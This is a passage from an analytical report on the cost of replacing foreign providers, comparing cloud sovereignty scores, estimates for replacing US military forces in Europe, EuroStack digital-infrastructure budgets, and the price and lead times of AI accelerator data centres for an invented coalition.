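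The case is more useful for showing how much the ease of finding a substitute varies between tasks. Several companies could offer a general model for analysis and planning, but Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model for cyber security, seems to have been harder to match. Michael said in May that it had particular abilities to find and patch vulnerabilities, and that the government was handling it separately. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the former officials cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as an example of what could be lost because of the ban. A dependency map that gave Anthropic a single entry and one recovery time would have missed that difference.

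### What sovereignty scores weigh

Governments often want one number that ranks providers or countries by how independent they are. The European Commission devised such a score for a €180 million purchase of cloud services. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) gives each bidder points under eight objectives, divides them by the maximum for that objective and adds them up with these weights:

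| Objective | Main concern | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Ownership, financing and control | 15% |
| Legal and jurisdictional | Exposure to foreign laws and orders | 10% |
| Data and AI | Control of data, encryption and AI services | 10% |
| Operational | Ability to run the service without foreign help | 15% |
| Supply chain | Origin of hardware and software | 20% |
| Technology | Open standards and open software | 15% |
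| Security and compliance | Control of security operations and audits | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | Energy use and raw materials | 5% |

A provider could score zero on the legal objective because a foreign government can order it to stop, get full marks for everything else, and still total 90%. A second provider that is fully protected from foreign orders but gets half marks for everything else would score 55%. A buyer who ranked the two by score would choose the first, even though a foreign order could shut it down. The 90% is an upper limit, because that exposure would probably lose the provider points under other objectives too. The Commission explains that it gave legal matters a low weight because the purchasing procedure already contained strong legal safeguards.

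CISPE, a trade association of European cloud companies, attacked the score soon after the Commission published it. Its *No Such Thing as “75% Sovereign”* (2025) compares sovereign services to organic food, which can't be 75% organic, and argues that averaging "leaves ample room to hide inconvenient truths". A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *EU efforts to reduce reliance on US hyperscalers under fire* worried that a provider could collect enough points for a high score without offering real sovereignty. CISPE has an interest in this, since its members compete with American companies and it promotes its own label, but its point about averaging is correct.

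Besides the weighted score, the Commission gives each bidder a level from 0 to 4 for each of the eight objectives, and rejects any bidder that falls below the minimum on even one. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* sets the overall level at the lowest of the eight and uses the weighted score only to compare bidders who have passed. If the buyer sets a high enough minimum for legal exposure, the provider with 90% is rejected before scores are compared. This is sensible, because strong results on other objectives can't make up for a failure that would stop the service.

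How well the minimum protects a buyer depends on the level it sets, and for this purchase the Commission required level 2. According to the Commission's guidance, a level 2 service continues if the provider loses access to the underlying technology, but it gets no more updates or security patches. A planner would want to know how long the service could safely run without them, but level 2 doesn't specify this time to survive.

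Four groups won contracts in April 2026. Three reached level 3, and the fourth, led by the Belgian company Proximus, reached level 2 with a service that European companies run on Google Cloud technology. The European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) describes level 3 as immune to supply-chain disruption from outside the EU. This is hard to reconcile with the guidance, which states that level 4 isn't relevant today because Europe depends on others for chips and hardware. A level 3 provider might keep its existing servers running, but a foreign government could still stop the sale of new ones.

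Relying on the lowest level also has a drawback. If every provider depends on foreign chips, none can reach level 4, and the buyer can't use that level to distinguish a well-protected provider from a weaker one. The Commission is considering a looser definition for this reason. The weighted score does separate such providers, but it can understate the weakness they share. According to European Cloud (2026), the cloud company Safespring gave itself 86.25% while acknowledging that it relies on hardware from outside the EU.

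Both the levels and the score also depend heavily on what bidders say about themselves. The Commission asked 43 questions, 19 of them separately for each technical layer to find hidden suppliers, and found that checking the answers took considerable effort. A proposed EU law would also use levels. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes a top level that rules out foreign control and requires effective control over critical software and supply chains.

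Academic indices that use a weighted sum have no minimum to correct them. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, define a country's sovereignty as:

S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N

D, C, M and N are a country's capacities in data, compute, models and norms (local languages and values), each between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, a country with no compute could still score close to 0.75. Singh and Sengupta recognise that models need both data and compute, so they add a bonus to M that depends on the product of the two. Without compute the bonus disappears, but enough direct spending on models can still bring M close to 1. If the formula multiplied the four capacities instead, a country with no compute would score zero.

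*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), from Stanford University, ranks 36 countries on 42 indicators, using weights chosen by experts. It measures how active a country is in AI, but a very active country can still depend on a single foreign supplier.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) listed 184 projects outside the United States and China by June 2026. To qualify, a project needs material government support, a stated national purpose and a substantial investment, which for infrastructure means at least $2 million where the budget is public. The methodology uses no weights and does not score countries. More than three-fifths of the projects disclosed a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those projects involved an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner had risen from 31% to 37% since April.

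That rise may overstate the growth in independence, because the 37% may include projects that still depend on American chips. CNAS says it counts any company whose technology is a critical dependency as a partner, including hardware makers. Yet its entry for A.X K1, a South Korean language model, lists only Korean partners, even though it records that SK Telecom trained the model on as many as 1,536 Nvidia GPUs. The entry for a planned health supercomputer in Spain lists only Spanish and EU partners and gives the accelerators as "not specified".

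## Replacement cost, and what defence estimates show about it

Replacement cost is everything a coalition would pay and lose to restore a function without the provider that used to support it. Two careful estimates for the same withdrawal can differ tenfold because the analysts priced different things. For example, several research institutes have estimated what Europe would need if the United States withdrew its forces, and their totals differ widely.

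### What the sum contains

An analyst first has to decide whether to price a like-for-like replacement or a functional one. For provider A's compute in the invented coalition, a like-for-like replacement means 60,000 accelerators, and a functional one means the 15,000 needed to cover the shortfall.

The estimate then needs five components. This table gives them for functional replacement of A's accelerators over five years, with invented prices.

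| Component | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Buying and installing 15,000 accelerators at €40,000 each | €600 million |
| Migration | Moving data, adapting software and testing the result | €50 million |
| Staff | 100 people at €100,000 a year | €50 million |
| Operation | Power, repairs and software at €6,000 a year per accelerator | €450 million |
| Interim loss | 240,000 lost accelerator-months at €1,000 each | €240 million |
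| Total | | €1,390 million |

The lost accelerator-months come from the 16-month gap between the end of the coalition's standby contract and the arrival of its new machines. The €1,000 is what members lose by going without one accelerator for a month, after deducting the fee they no longer pay A.

The purchase price of €600 million is less than half the total cost of owning the machines. The total also includes staff and operating costs, which grow with the period covered. Over ten years, these would come to €1 billion instead of €500 million, and the coalition would probably have to replace worn-out accelerators as well. The total is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst states the period.

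The €1,390 million is also a gross figure. If A charged €1,000 a month for each accelerator, the coalition would save €900 million in rent on these 15,000 over five years, so the withdrawal would leave it €490 million worse off. Members need the gross figure to know how much money to raise, and the net figure to know how much the withdrawal would cost them.

Interim loss is the hardest component to price because a late warning about a dangerous model, unlike a delayed training run, has no rough market value. The analyst can report the missed tests or lost accelerator-months alongside the monetary costs instead of making up a price. Spending more may not reduce this loss if manufacturers can't deliver any sooner.

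### A trillion dollars for European defence

In May 2025 the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, estimated that replacing the main American conventional forces committed to Europe would cost about $1 trillion. The report's scenario, summarised in IISS's *NATO with out united states , cost analysis* (2025), begins with a ceasefire in Ukraine by mid-2025. The United States then announces that it will start leaving NATO and begins moving troops, equipment and stocks out of Europe to concentrate on the Indo-Pacific. Russia rebuilds its army and could threaten the Baltic states as early as 2027. The institute uses this scenario to clarify what governments would have to decide, and doesn't treat it as inevitable.

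The analysts then estimated what Europe would lose, including 128,000 American troops. According to Scrolli, an online magazine, this is the number the United States would probably contribute to a war against Russia in Europe. It includes troops promised in a crisis as well as those already in place. A standby contract for accelerators similarly has value before anyone uses it.

Harding (2025), in *Europe faces $1 trillion military bill to replace US might on continent*, gives quantities and prices for the equipment. Apart from munitions, the largest items are:

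| Equipment | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft | 400 | Up to $64 billion |
| Destroyers | 20 | $50 billion |
| Air-defence batteries | 27 | $35 billion |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 2,400 | $25 billion |
| Nuclear submarines | 10 | $22 billion |
| Tanks | 600 | $18 billion |

Harding also lists $25 billion of missiles and torpedoes for the ships and submarines and up to $16 billion of missiles for the aircraft, as well as four aircraft carriers, 200 attack helicopters, drones and artillery. The items with a price add up to about $291 billion.

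That sum fits the range in *Replacing US military support in Europe would cost $1T* (Coi, 2025), which puts the purchases at $226 billion to $344 billion, depending on the quality of the equipment. With the cheapest equipment, Europe would spend $86.7 billion at sea, $88.2 billion in the air and $51.2 billion on land. But Harding's own total for purchases is "almost $400 billion", well above the sum of the listed items, and Espreso's *Europe may face $300 billion defense bill if U.S. steps back* (2025) gives the top of the range as a minimum, "at least $344 billion".

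Purchases make up at most about a third of the $1 trillion total. The remaining $656 billion to $774 billion would pay for maintenance, personnel and support over 25 years, the working life the institute assumed for the equipment. The whole programme would cost an average of $40 billion a year, though governments would have to pay for much of the equipment early on.

The 25 years over which costs are counted are the time Europe would spend owning the equipment. A government could buy a tank in year two and still pay its crew in year twenty. Coi confuses this period with the time to recover in writing that it would take "a quarter century to replace the Americans". The time to recover depends on orders, factories and training, and differs between items. Harding notes that a nuclear submarine takes a decade to build.

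The trillion estimate also leaves out some of what Europe would find hardest to replace. Coi lists nuclear weapons, as well as command and control, coordination, space, intelligence and surveillance, which are harder to cost. The institute's summary says Europe would have to make up for lost intelligence and satellites and fill senior NATO posts, so the analysts recognised these needs but did not include them in the total.

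Europe has a large shortfall in space. The National's *Europe warned of gaping defence holes when US departs* (2025) reports a later IISS study, which found that SpaceX's Falcon 9 launched more times in the first half of 2025 than Europe's Ariane and Vega rockets combined had since 2015. Even if Europe paid for new surveillance satellites, it might have to wait for a rocket or buy the launch from an American company.

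The trillion figure also doesn't account for the danger Europe would face while it rebuilt, a period the institute calls a "window of vulnerability". Coi reports that European industry couldn't meet the extra demand in the short term even with unlimited funds, because it lacks capacity, skilled workers and secure supplies. Navies and air forces would be most affected, because manufacturers had added little capacity for ships and aircraft. Together, these make up more than three-quarters of the purchases at the low end of the range.

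### Why other defence estimates differ

The same institute had published a much smaller estimate six years earlier. *How much would it cost to defend Europe without U.S. help?* (World Economic Forum, 2019), the authors' own summary, describes two scenarios. In the first, Europe had to protect the world's sea lanes without the United States, which would take $94 billion to $110 billion of investment. In the second, Russia occupied Lithuania and part of Poland after the United States had left NATO, and Europe needed another $288 billion to $357 billion to be able to drive Russian forces out.

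The 2019 figures cover only the purchase of equipment, and the matching range from 2025 is $226 billion to $344 billion. The two ranges mostly overlap, even before any adjustment for inflation. Most of the apparent increase from $357 billion to $1 trillion comes from adding 25 years of crews, maintenance and support.

The methods also differ, although the results look alike. In 2019 the analysts worked out which forces Europe would need to win a limited regional war, compared them with what it already had and priced the difference. This is functional replacement, where the essential need is the ability to win that war. In 2025 they priced equipment equivalent to what the Americans would take away. The 2019 method gives a lower cost if Europe already has forces to spare, and a higher one if it has gaps even with American help.

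The accuracy of a functional estimate depends on how well it accounts for what remains. The political scientist Barry Posen argued in *Europe can defend itself* (2020) that Europe was better able to defend itself than the IISS had suggested. If he is right, the shortfall was smaller. The 2019 IISS study also estimated that rebuilding would take up to 20 years, with significant progress after ten and 15, because of limited factory capacity, slow decisions, and the time needed to recruit people and train new units.

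Bruegel's *Defending Europe without the US* (2025), published jointly with the Kiel Institute, considers replacing a larger American contribution. NATO planners assume that, if Russia attacked, up to 200,000 more American troops would join the 100,000 stationed in Europe. Bruegel therefore calculates what Europe would need to match the fighting capacity of 300,000 US troops, which is roughly 50 new European brigades. It estimates that European defence spending would have to rise by about €250 billion a year in the short term, from about 2% of GDP to around 3.5%.

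| | IISS, 2019 (regional war) | IISS, 2025 | Bruegel, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Forces to win a limited regional war | Main US conventional forces, with 128,000 troops | Fighting capacity of 300,000 US troops |
| Main estimate | $288–357 billion | About $1 trillion | About €250 billion a year |
| What the money covers | Equipment | Equipment and 25 years of use | A general rise in defence spending |
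| Tanks | Not given in the summary | 600 | At least 1,400 |
| Not covered | A full continental war | Space, intelligence, command and nuclear weapons | Nuclear deterrence |

Bruegel's annual figure of €250 billion is more than six times the IISS average of $40 billion, and the difference in troop numbers explains only part of the gap. The IISS spreads its costs over 25 years and counts only spending beyond the increases governments had already planned. Bruegel measures from current spending, so its figure includes some purchases that the IISS assumed Europe would make anyway. Multiplying Bruegel's figure by 25 to compare the totals would be a mistake, because the figure covers an urgent build-up rather than the lifetime cost of a fixed list of equipment.

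Bruegel's estimate concentrates on land war, so it differs from the IISS estimate in equipment as well as total cost. Besides the tanks, Bruegel calls for at least 2,000 infantry fighting vehicles and 700 artillery pieces, compared with 2,400 and 100 in Harding's account of the IISS list. It also includes a million artillery shells, enough for 90 days of intense fighting. Much of the IISS estimate goes to destroyers, submarines and carriers, which would do little to stop a Russian column in Lithuania but matter for keeping Atlantic sea routes open.

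It is hard to check how Bruegel gets from the equipment to its €250 billion figure. At the €28 million Germany paid for each of its recent Leopard tanks, 1,400 tanks would be a one-time cost of about €40 billion, and Bruegel expects larger orders to lower the price. The rest would have to cover other equipment, ammunition, recruitment and training, but Bruegel doesn't itemise these costs and acknowledges that the calculation "is not straightforward". The figure is more useful as a rough budget estimate than as the price of a particular force.

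A narrower function can be far cheaper to replace. The same Bruegel paper estimates that Europe could replace American military aid to Ukraine, worth €20 billion in 2024, by spending another 0.12% of GDP. Bruegel is less sure that Europe could get the weapons without American factories than that it could find the money. Both figures estimate the cost of an American withdrawal, but the earlier one is more than ten times larger because it covers an army for Europe rather than aid to Ukraine's.

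Posen (2025), in *European Military Autonomy*, sets a much lower near-term target. European forces should be "good enough" to deter Russia rather than as good as the Americans "on their best day". As an initial goal, he adopts an earlier NATO plan to have ten brigades and 30 fighter squadrons ready to move east within 30 days. These forces would gather in Poland, whose army already has 14 brigades, and threaten any exposed Russian flank.

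Europe already has most of these forces. France, Germany and Britain have 21 combat brigades between them, and Posen expects roughly seven to ten of these (a third to a half) to be deployable at first. NATO's non-US members have 112 fighter squadrons, and he estimates that 54 could go to a war in northern or central Europe. The first money should therefore go on maintenance, training, full staffing, ammunition and better railways, and Europe does not need to buy 400 aircraft first.

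Posen's plan carries more risk than like-for-like replacement. NATO set the goal when the Russian army was smaller but had more equipment. He assumes that an average Western brigade is at least 50% more capable than its Russian counterpart, but this is his own judgement and could prove wrong. He also leaves nuclear deterrence aside and says his argument is moot if Europe has no answer to Russian nuclear threats. A cheap functional replacement always depends on such assumptions about the minimum capability needed, which deserve to be checked as carefully as the prices.

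### Command, intelligence and integration

A complete list of equipment can still leave out what makes the equipment work together. *A European Way of War Without the United States* (Stewart, 2026, in the IISS journal *Survival*) examines how European forces would fight if American support were missing when they needed it. European NATO members have at least as many weapons as Russia in several categories, but Stewart argues that their most serious loss would be integration, the ability to combine weapons and information from many countries into one operation.

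Suppose a satellite spots a column of Russian vehicles at night. Analysts have to confirm what it is, a headquarters has to choose who should attack it, and the location has to reach a ship or aircraft, perhaps from another country, before the vehicles move. Americans now do much of this work and set most of the technical standards it relies on. Stewart expects each step to take longer without the Americans, so the same number of aircraft would hit fewer targets.

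A count of jobs would understate how hard it would be to replace the Americans in NATO's operational command. They are a minority of the staff, but they hold many of the senior posts and the jobs that combine intelligence, targeting, cyber operations and space. European officers could fill those posts, but they wouldn't have their predecessors' access to American intelligence, and few have run a campaign of that size.

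The 2011 war in Libya supports Stewart's argument. European air forces flew most of the strike missions, against a weak opponent, but relied heavily on the United States for surveillance, aerial refuelling and help with targeting. Several also ran short of precision munitions. But Kosovo is a reason not to credit American leadership with too much. In 1999 NATO's American commander ordered British troops to block Russian forces at Pristina airport, and the British general on the ground refused.

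Money can buy parts of this capability, such as satellites and communications, but Stewart writes that these are "not simply procurement challenges". He expects production to grow faster than command experience and political agreement. Some obstacles also result from governments' choices, which a bigger budget wouldn't change by itself. ECFR's *Making defence European again* points out that the European Union lacks the command structures for large operations mostly because its member states never gave it the authority or means to have them.

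Bruegel observes that 300,000 American troops, in large units under one command, have much more combat power than the same number spread over 29 national armies. Europe would therefore have to recruit more than 300,000 people or coordinate its armies better. The extra capacity needed to get the same result is a rough measure of the effect of poor integration, although Bruegel doesn't estimate how many more troops that would be.

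A coalition could make the same calculation for compute. Suppose its essential work needs 55,000 accelerators when one system schedules jobs across the whole pool, but 70,000 when each site runs its own queue, because some machines then stand idle while others are full. If A ran the scheduling system, losing A would add 15,000 accelerators to the essential need. An analyst who priced only A's machines would leave out that increase, and a good replacement for the scheduler might be worth more than another data centre.

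Buying the same equipment may also preserve the dependency. Harding's examples of what Europe would need include F-35 fighters, P-8 submarine hunters and Patriot air-defence batteries, all of them American. Stewart explains that these systems need American spare parts, software and data updates. If the supply stopped, they would stay in service at first, but repairs would take longer and their sensors would become less effective. Coi reports that Europe has no home-made rocket artillery or stealth fighters to buy instead.

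Like-for-like replacement could therefore cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still leave the original provider with power over the replacement. Similarly, a coalition that replaces rented American accelerators with American accelerators it owns gains time, because installed machines keep running, but it still needs US permission to buy more. The estimate should state which suppliers the replacement depends on and how long it would work without them.

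Stewart deliberately chose a severe case, in which fighting starts with today's forces, before anyone can fill the gaps. He expects a noticeable improvement within two or three years if current investment continues. He gives no prices and doesn't measure how much slower European operations would be. His article is a strong reason to treat $1 trillion as an incomplete figure, but it can't be used to work out how much to add.

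### €300 billion or €5 trillion for Europe's digital services

Estimates for replacing American digital services in Europe vary even more than those for defence. The best-known proposal is EuroStack, a plan for European digital infrastructure. According to AI Now Institute's *European Digital Independence Building the EuroStack* (2024), the plan includes cloud computing, advanced chips, AI, digital identity, shared data spaces and payment systems. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *EuroStack*, an analysis led by the economist Francesca Bria for the German foundation, puts the cost at around €300 billion over roughly a decade.

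Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include American technology companies, estimated €5 trillion, according to Biometric Update's *EU looks to tech sovereignty with EuroStack amid trade war*. That is about 17 times as much for what looks like the same project.

According to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Debunking EuroStack myths*, the trade group behind the higher figure added up what Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had spent on research, development and infrastructure. The alliance, which represents smaller European technology firms and supports EuroStack, calls this "fundamentally misleading" because nobody proposes to copy everything those companies do. It wants Europe to invest in selected parts of the digital supply chain and build on existing strengths, such as chip-making machines and open-source software.

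The alliance is right that what six companies spent in the past is a poor guide to what Europe would have to spend now. Some of that money went on phones, failed projects and data centres for customers on other continents, and a newcomer can start from published research and free software that the pioneers didn't have. The €5 trillion total may also leave out costs that Europe would face, since a cloud company's spending on research and buildings doesn't include what its customers would pay to move their data and rewrite their programs. Even with those costs added, the total would be a poor estimate of what EuroStack would cost, because the plan's supporters don't intend to build most of what it covers.

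Evidence that €5 trillion is too high doesn't establish that €300 billion is enough. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, defends the €300 billion figure by comparing it with much larger programmes, including China's ten-year plan for technological independence, which it prices at €1.4 trillion. The comparison makes €300 billion look affordable, but it doesn't explain why Europe could become independent for about a fifth of the money, although China's plan covered many industries besides digital services.

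It also matters who would pay. Bertelsmann Stiftung's short presentation doesn't say who would make the "investments" it describes, whereas the DIGITAL SME Alliance describes about €300 billion as the public investment needed. If governments paid €300 billion and companies matched it, the infrastructure would cost €600 billion. The trade group's €5 trillion is corporate spending, so comparing it with a public budget means comparing the whole cost of one project with part of the cost of another.

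*EuroStack's Hypocrisy*, from another Brussels think tank, ECIPE, gives a third estimate, for cloud services alone. It argues that a rule to buy European would require annual investment to reach $157 billion in 2030 and $1.2 trillion by 2050, or up to 6.4% of the EU's GDP. If spending grew by the same percentage each year between those dates, it would total about $11 trillion. Investment in 2030 alone would equal nearly half of EuroStack's ten-year budget.

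| Estimate | Scope | Period | Who pays | What Europe would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About €300 billion (Bertelsmann Stiftung, European DIGITAL SME Alliance) | Selected parts of the digital supply chain | About ten years | Governments, according to the alliance | Less dependence where it matters most |
| €5 trillion (Chamber of Progress, as Biometric Update reports it) | Products and infrastructure of six US companies | Past spending | Companies, in the original spending | Something close to a full copy |
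| $157 billion a year in 2030, rising to $1.2 trillion a year (ECIPE) | Cloud services | 2030 to 2050 | Not divided between governments and companies | A purely European cloud that competes worldwide |

Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about what Europe should get for its money. ECIPE estimates the cost of a European cloud industry that can compete globally, and that cost keeps rising as the American companies keep investing. A government that only wants to keep hospitals, tax offices and payment systems working after a withdrawal needs enough capacity for those systems, software they can run on, and people to move and maintain them. It doesn't have to match the newest American service every year.

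All these organisations also have reasons to prefer a particular answer. American technology companies would lose business if Europe bought from its own suppliers, and smaller European firms would gain some of it. €300 billion is the more believable budget for a partial programme, but a finance ministry couldn't use it to work out how much protection the money would buy. The ministry would need to know which services had to survive, at what level each had to run, and how much it would cost to move and operate them, minus what customers already pay American suppliers.

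## What it would take to replace shared compute

The cost estimate for replacing provider A's accelerators used an invented price of €40,000 each. Market prices in 2026 are about four times as high, including the memory, network, building and power supply each accelerator needs. A coalition also needs cloud software to share the machines among its members and operators to run them. It can get some of these within months, but others take years.

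### The price of an installed accelerator

The brokerage Bernstein estimated in June 2026 that a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips would cost $47 billion. According to 許's Taiwanese news report on the estimate, *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！伯恩斯坦揭露輝達Vera Rubin天價建置成本*, the site would hold 3,557 racks of 72 accelerators, or about 256,000 in all. That works out at $184,000 per accelerator.

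| Part | Cost per accelerator |
|---|---|
| Processors | $56,000 |
| Memory and storage | $44,000 |
| Networking | $17,000 |
| Power and cooling equipment in the rack | $4,000 |
| Land, buildings, substations and site cooling | $59,000 |

These add up to about $4,000 less than the total because the rack components Bernstein lists add up to $8.7 million, but it puts the price of the rack at $9.1 million.

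The site costs are in line with a separate survey by the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield, reported in Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026). New data centres in the United States and Canada cost an average of $17.6 million per megawatt without chips, and electrical infrastructure makes up 21% of that. At Bernstein's density, electrical infrastructure costs about $14,000 per accelerator.

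Other estimates for a gigawatt site differ mainly in their hardware costs. A Bloomberg scenario for Texas, also reported in Exame, totals $30 billion. It includes $17.1 billion for chips and servers, about half of Bernstein's figure for racks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which corresponds to a larger site than Bernstein's gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the price at $50 billion in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*.

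Woodward and Rogoyski, citing a consultancy, give a much lower figure of $3 billion to $5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, or $30,000 to $50,000 per GPU. They also put the cluster's power at 130 to 180 megawatts and the cost of a gigawatt site at nearly $40 billion, which together imply about $5 billion to $7 billion for the cluster. The lower range may leave out the building or assume older chips. A coalition that used that range to budget for 15,000 new accelerators would set aside $450 million to $750 million and run out of money early.

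Prices have also risen quickly. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) gives Bernstein's late-2025 estimate of $5.9 million for a rack of Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation, including the rack's share of the site. That was about $82,000 per accelerator, less than half the 2026 figure for Vera Rubin. Memory explains part of the increase. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that each new rack contains about $2 million of memory. But a Vera Rubin rack can do 3.5 times as many low-precision calculations per second as a Blackwell rack, so the cost of a given amount of computing has fallen by about a third.

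### Three cases for the invented coalition

At Bernstein's price and power use, these are the costs of covering the coalition's two possible shortfalls and of replacing A like for like:

| Case | Accelerators | Cost | Power for the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall if C owns its chips | 15,000 | $2.8 billion | 59 megawatts |
| Shortfall if C rents from A | 30,000 | $5.5 billion | 117 megawatts |
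| Like-for-like replacement of A | 60,000 | $11.0 billion | 234 megawatts |

The budget changes by more than $2.7 billion depending on who owns C's machines, and asking C takes almost no effort. The choice of price estimate makes a smaller difference. The first case would cost between $1.8 billion and $2.9 billion using the Bloomberg and Nvidia figures for a gigawatt, with the same number of accelerators on the site.

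These cases replace accelerators one for one. If A's machines were Blackwells, about 4,300 Vera Rubin accelerators could in theory do the work of 15,000. They would cost about $800 million and draw about 17 megawatts. In practice the saving would probably be smaller, because few programs reach a chip's maximum speed, and members who each need their own machines can't always share a faster one. A coalition should therefore state its essential need as an amount of work as well as a number of chips.

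Running costs are smaller than the purchase price but still large. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, Bernstein's electricity estimate comes to about $5,000 a year for each accelerator, or $76 million a year for 15,000. Annual depreciation is about six times as much if the coalition, like Bernstein, writes off the whole investment over six years.

### What sets the schedule

The coalition can order chips, a building and a power supply at the same time, but it can't start work until it has all three. Huang says it then takes another four to five months to assemble, connect and test the equipment, including the network. Nvidia wants to cut this to about one month by delivering larger, preassembled units starting in early 2027. This is the seller's own target, and it applies only to a site that is ready.

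A data center can be built fairly quickly. xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis aimed to reach a gigawatt in 12 months, the fastest of five such projects that Quartz (2026) lists from Epoch AI's research. The European Union expects its planned AI gigafactories to open within 18 months of signing a contract. Large sites also open in stages. Epoch AI forecast that one, Fairwater, would start its first phase in March 2026 and be fully operational 18 months later.

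Getting power usually takes longest. Woodward and Rogoyski describe lead times for power and cooling infrastructure as "measured in years". Developers will pay heavily to avoid the wait, and Cushman & Wakefield found that land with available power in the main American markets rose 51% in price in a year. xAI got around the lack of power with gas turbines, but BGR's *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* describes these as illegal, so a coalition of governments could hardly do the same.

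If a site already has power, chips are the most likely cause of delay. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has warned that the memory shortage could last "a few years", according to Exame's *Novo sistema de IA da Nvidia terá custo recorde por rack* (2026). A coalition would also compete with much larger buyers. The Carnegie Endowment puts the 2026 spending of America's biggest technology companies on compute clusters at about $670 billion, and an order for 15,000 accelerators would be worth about 0.4% of that.

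Cloud software and operators have no standard price per accelerator. The cost of moving software depends on how many programs members have to change, and the survey and analyst estimates of how long it takes to change clouds ranged from a few weeks to more than two years. Members can do much of this work on rented machines during construction, so it need not delay the opening if they start early. Experienced builders and operators are harder to get at short notice. In *The Moonshot*, a proposal for a multinational AI developer, Leicht (2026) expects an inexperienced group of countries to pay a premium for people who know how to build data centres.

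Functional replacement may be faster as well as cheaper, because it should be easier to find 59 megawatts at an existing site than 234 megawatts.

The earlier example assumed that replacement would take 18 months. With the same standby contract, which covers a shortfall of 15,000 for two months or 30,000 for one, a longer wait has this effect:

| Time to recover | Accelerator-months lost, shortfall of 15,000 | Accelerator-months lost, shortfall of 30,000 |
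|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 240,000 | 510,000 |
| 24 months | 330,000 | 690,000 |
| 36 months | 510,000 | 1,050,000 |

A wait of 36 months instead of 18 more than doubles the loss, whether power or chips cause the delay. The cause does affect the budget. If the racks for 15,000 accelerators arrive a year before the electricity, $1.9 billion of equipment sits idle and loses about $310 million in value, whereas an empty building waiting for chips loses value much more slowly. It therefore makes sense to secure the power before taking delivery of the chips, although in a shortage the coalition may have to order the chips first to keep its place in the queue.

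How much members lose while they wait depends heavily on what they use the machines for. Huang says a gigawatt site can earn $40 billion a year, so a three-month delay puts off $10 billion of revenue. Using Bernstein's figure for accelerators per gigawatt, this is about $13,000 per accelerator-month, compared with €1,000 in the earlier example. At that rate, losing 240,000 accelerator-months would cost $3.1 billion, more than the new machines would cost. Huang has a reason to make delay sound expensive, and his figure is revenue before costs. A coalition that does public research would lose much less money.

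Hardware prices may also rise during the wait. El Financiero's *¿Cuánto cuesta construir una ‘fábrica de IA’?* (2026) reports Huang's prediction that a gigawatt would soon cost $80 billion to $100 billion. But the price of replacing a fixed amount of computing could still fall if newer chips do more work.

### Training, running and testing models

Training a model is a large one-time effort. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares it with writing a book, and running the model with printing copies. The cost of training doesn't depend on how many people later use the model, which is why countries gain most from sharing that cost. Nobody needs an immediate answer from a training run, so members can postpone one for a few weeks without much harm. Moving the run to several smaller machines is much harder. Abecassis and colleagues think networks of data centres can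 share some of the work across borders, but expect concentrated compute to perform better.

The effect of a long delay on training depends on the coalition's goal. The price of a leading cluster has grown about 1.9 times a year, so a coalition that wants to keep up with the most advanced developers would pay about 2.6 times as much after 18 months. If it only wants to reproduce a fixed level of ability, waiting makes training cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the compute needed about every eight months, so after the 16-month gap in the example, the same result would take about a quarter of the compute.

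Running a model for users, called inference, can be done on smaller machines, but there is little room for delay. Users expect an immediate answer, and a hospital that relies on a model can't wait 18 months for a new data centre. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*, explain that inference needs machines spread out close to users, but not necessarily the latest chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run capable models for its government and critical services for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. This would cost far less than any of the three cases because it covers a smaller, essential need.

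Testing usually needs the least compute. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that one full attempt by a model at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65. Testers can queue the attempts and run them on a few machines, but the results lose their value if they arrive months after a model's release. The machines also need enough memory to hold the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, so testers need a group of linked accelerators even for a short test. Buying the 2,000 accelerators in the earlier cyber-testing example would cost about $370 million at Bernstein's price, so renting them from B or C would probably be better for occasional tests.

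If A withdrew, the coalition could use its remaining 40,000 accelerators for inference and urgent tests, and postpone training until the new machines arrived. This would reduce the harm from the shortfall, though not its size. It would not work if the coalition's main purpose was to train models.

### Europe's public computers

A coalition of European states could turn to EuroHPC, the joint organisation through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. Its most powerful machine, JUPITER, ranked fifth in the world in November 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026). The next machine on this scale, Alice Recoque in France, should arrive in 2027, a year later than Abecassis and colleagues expected.

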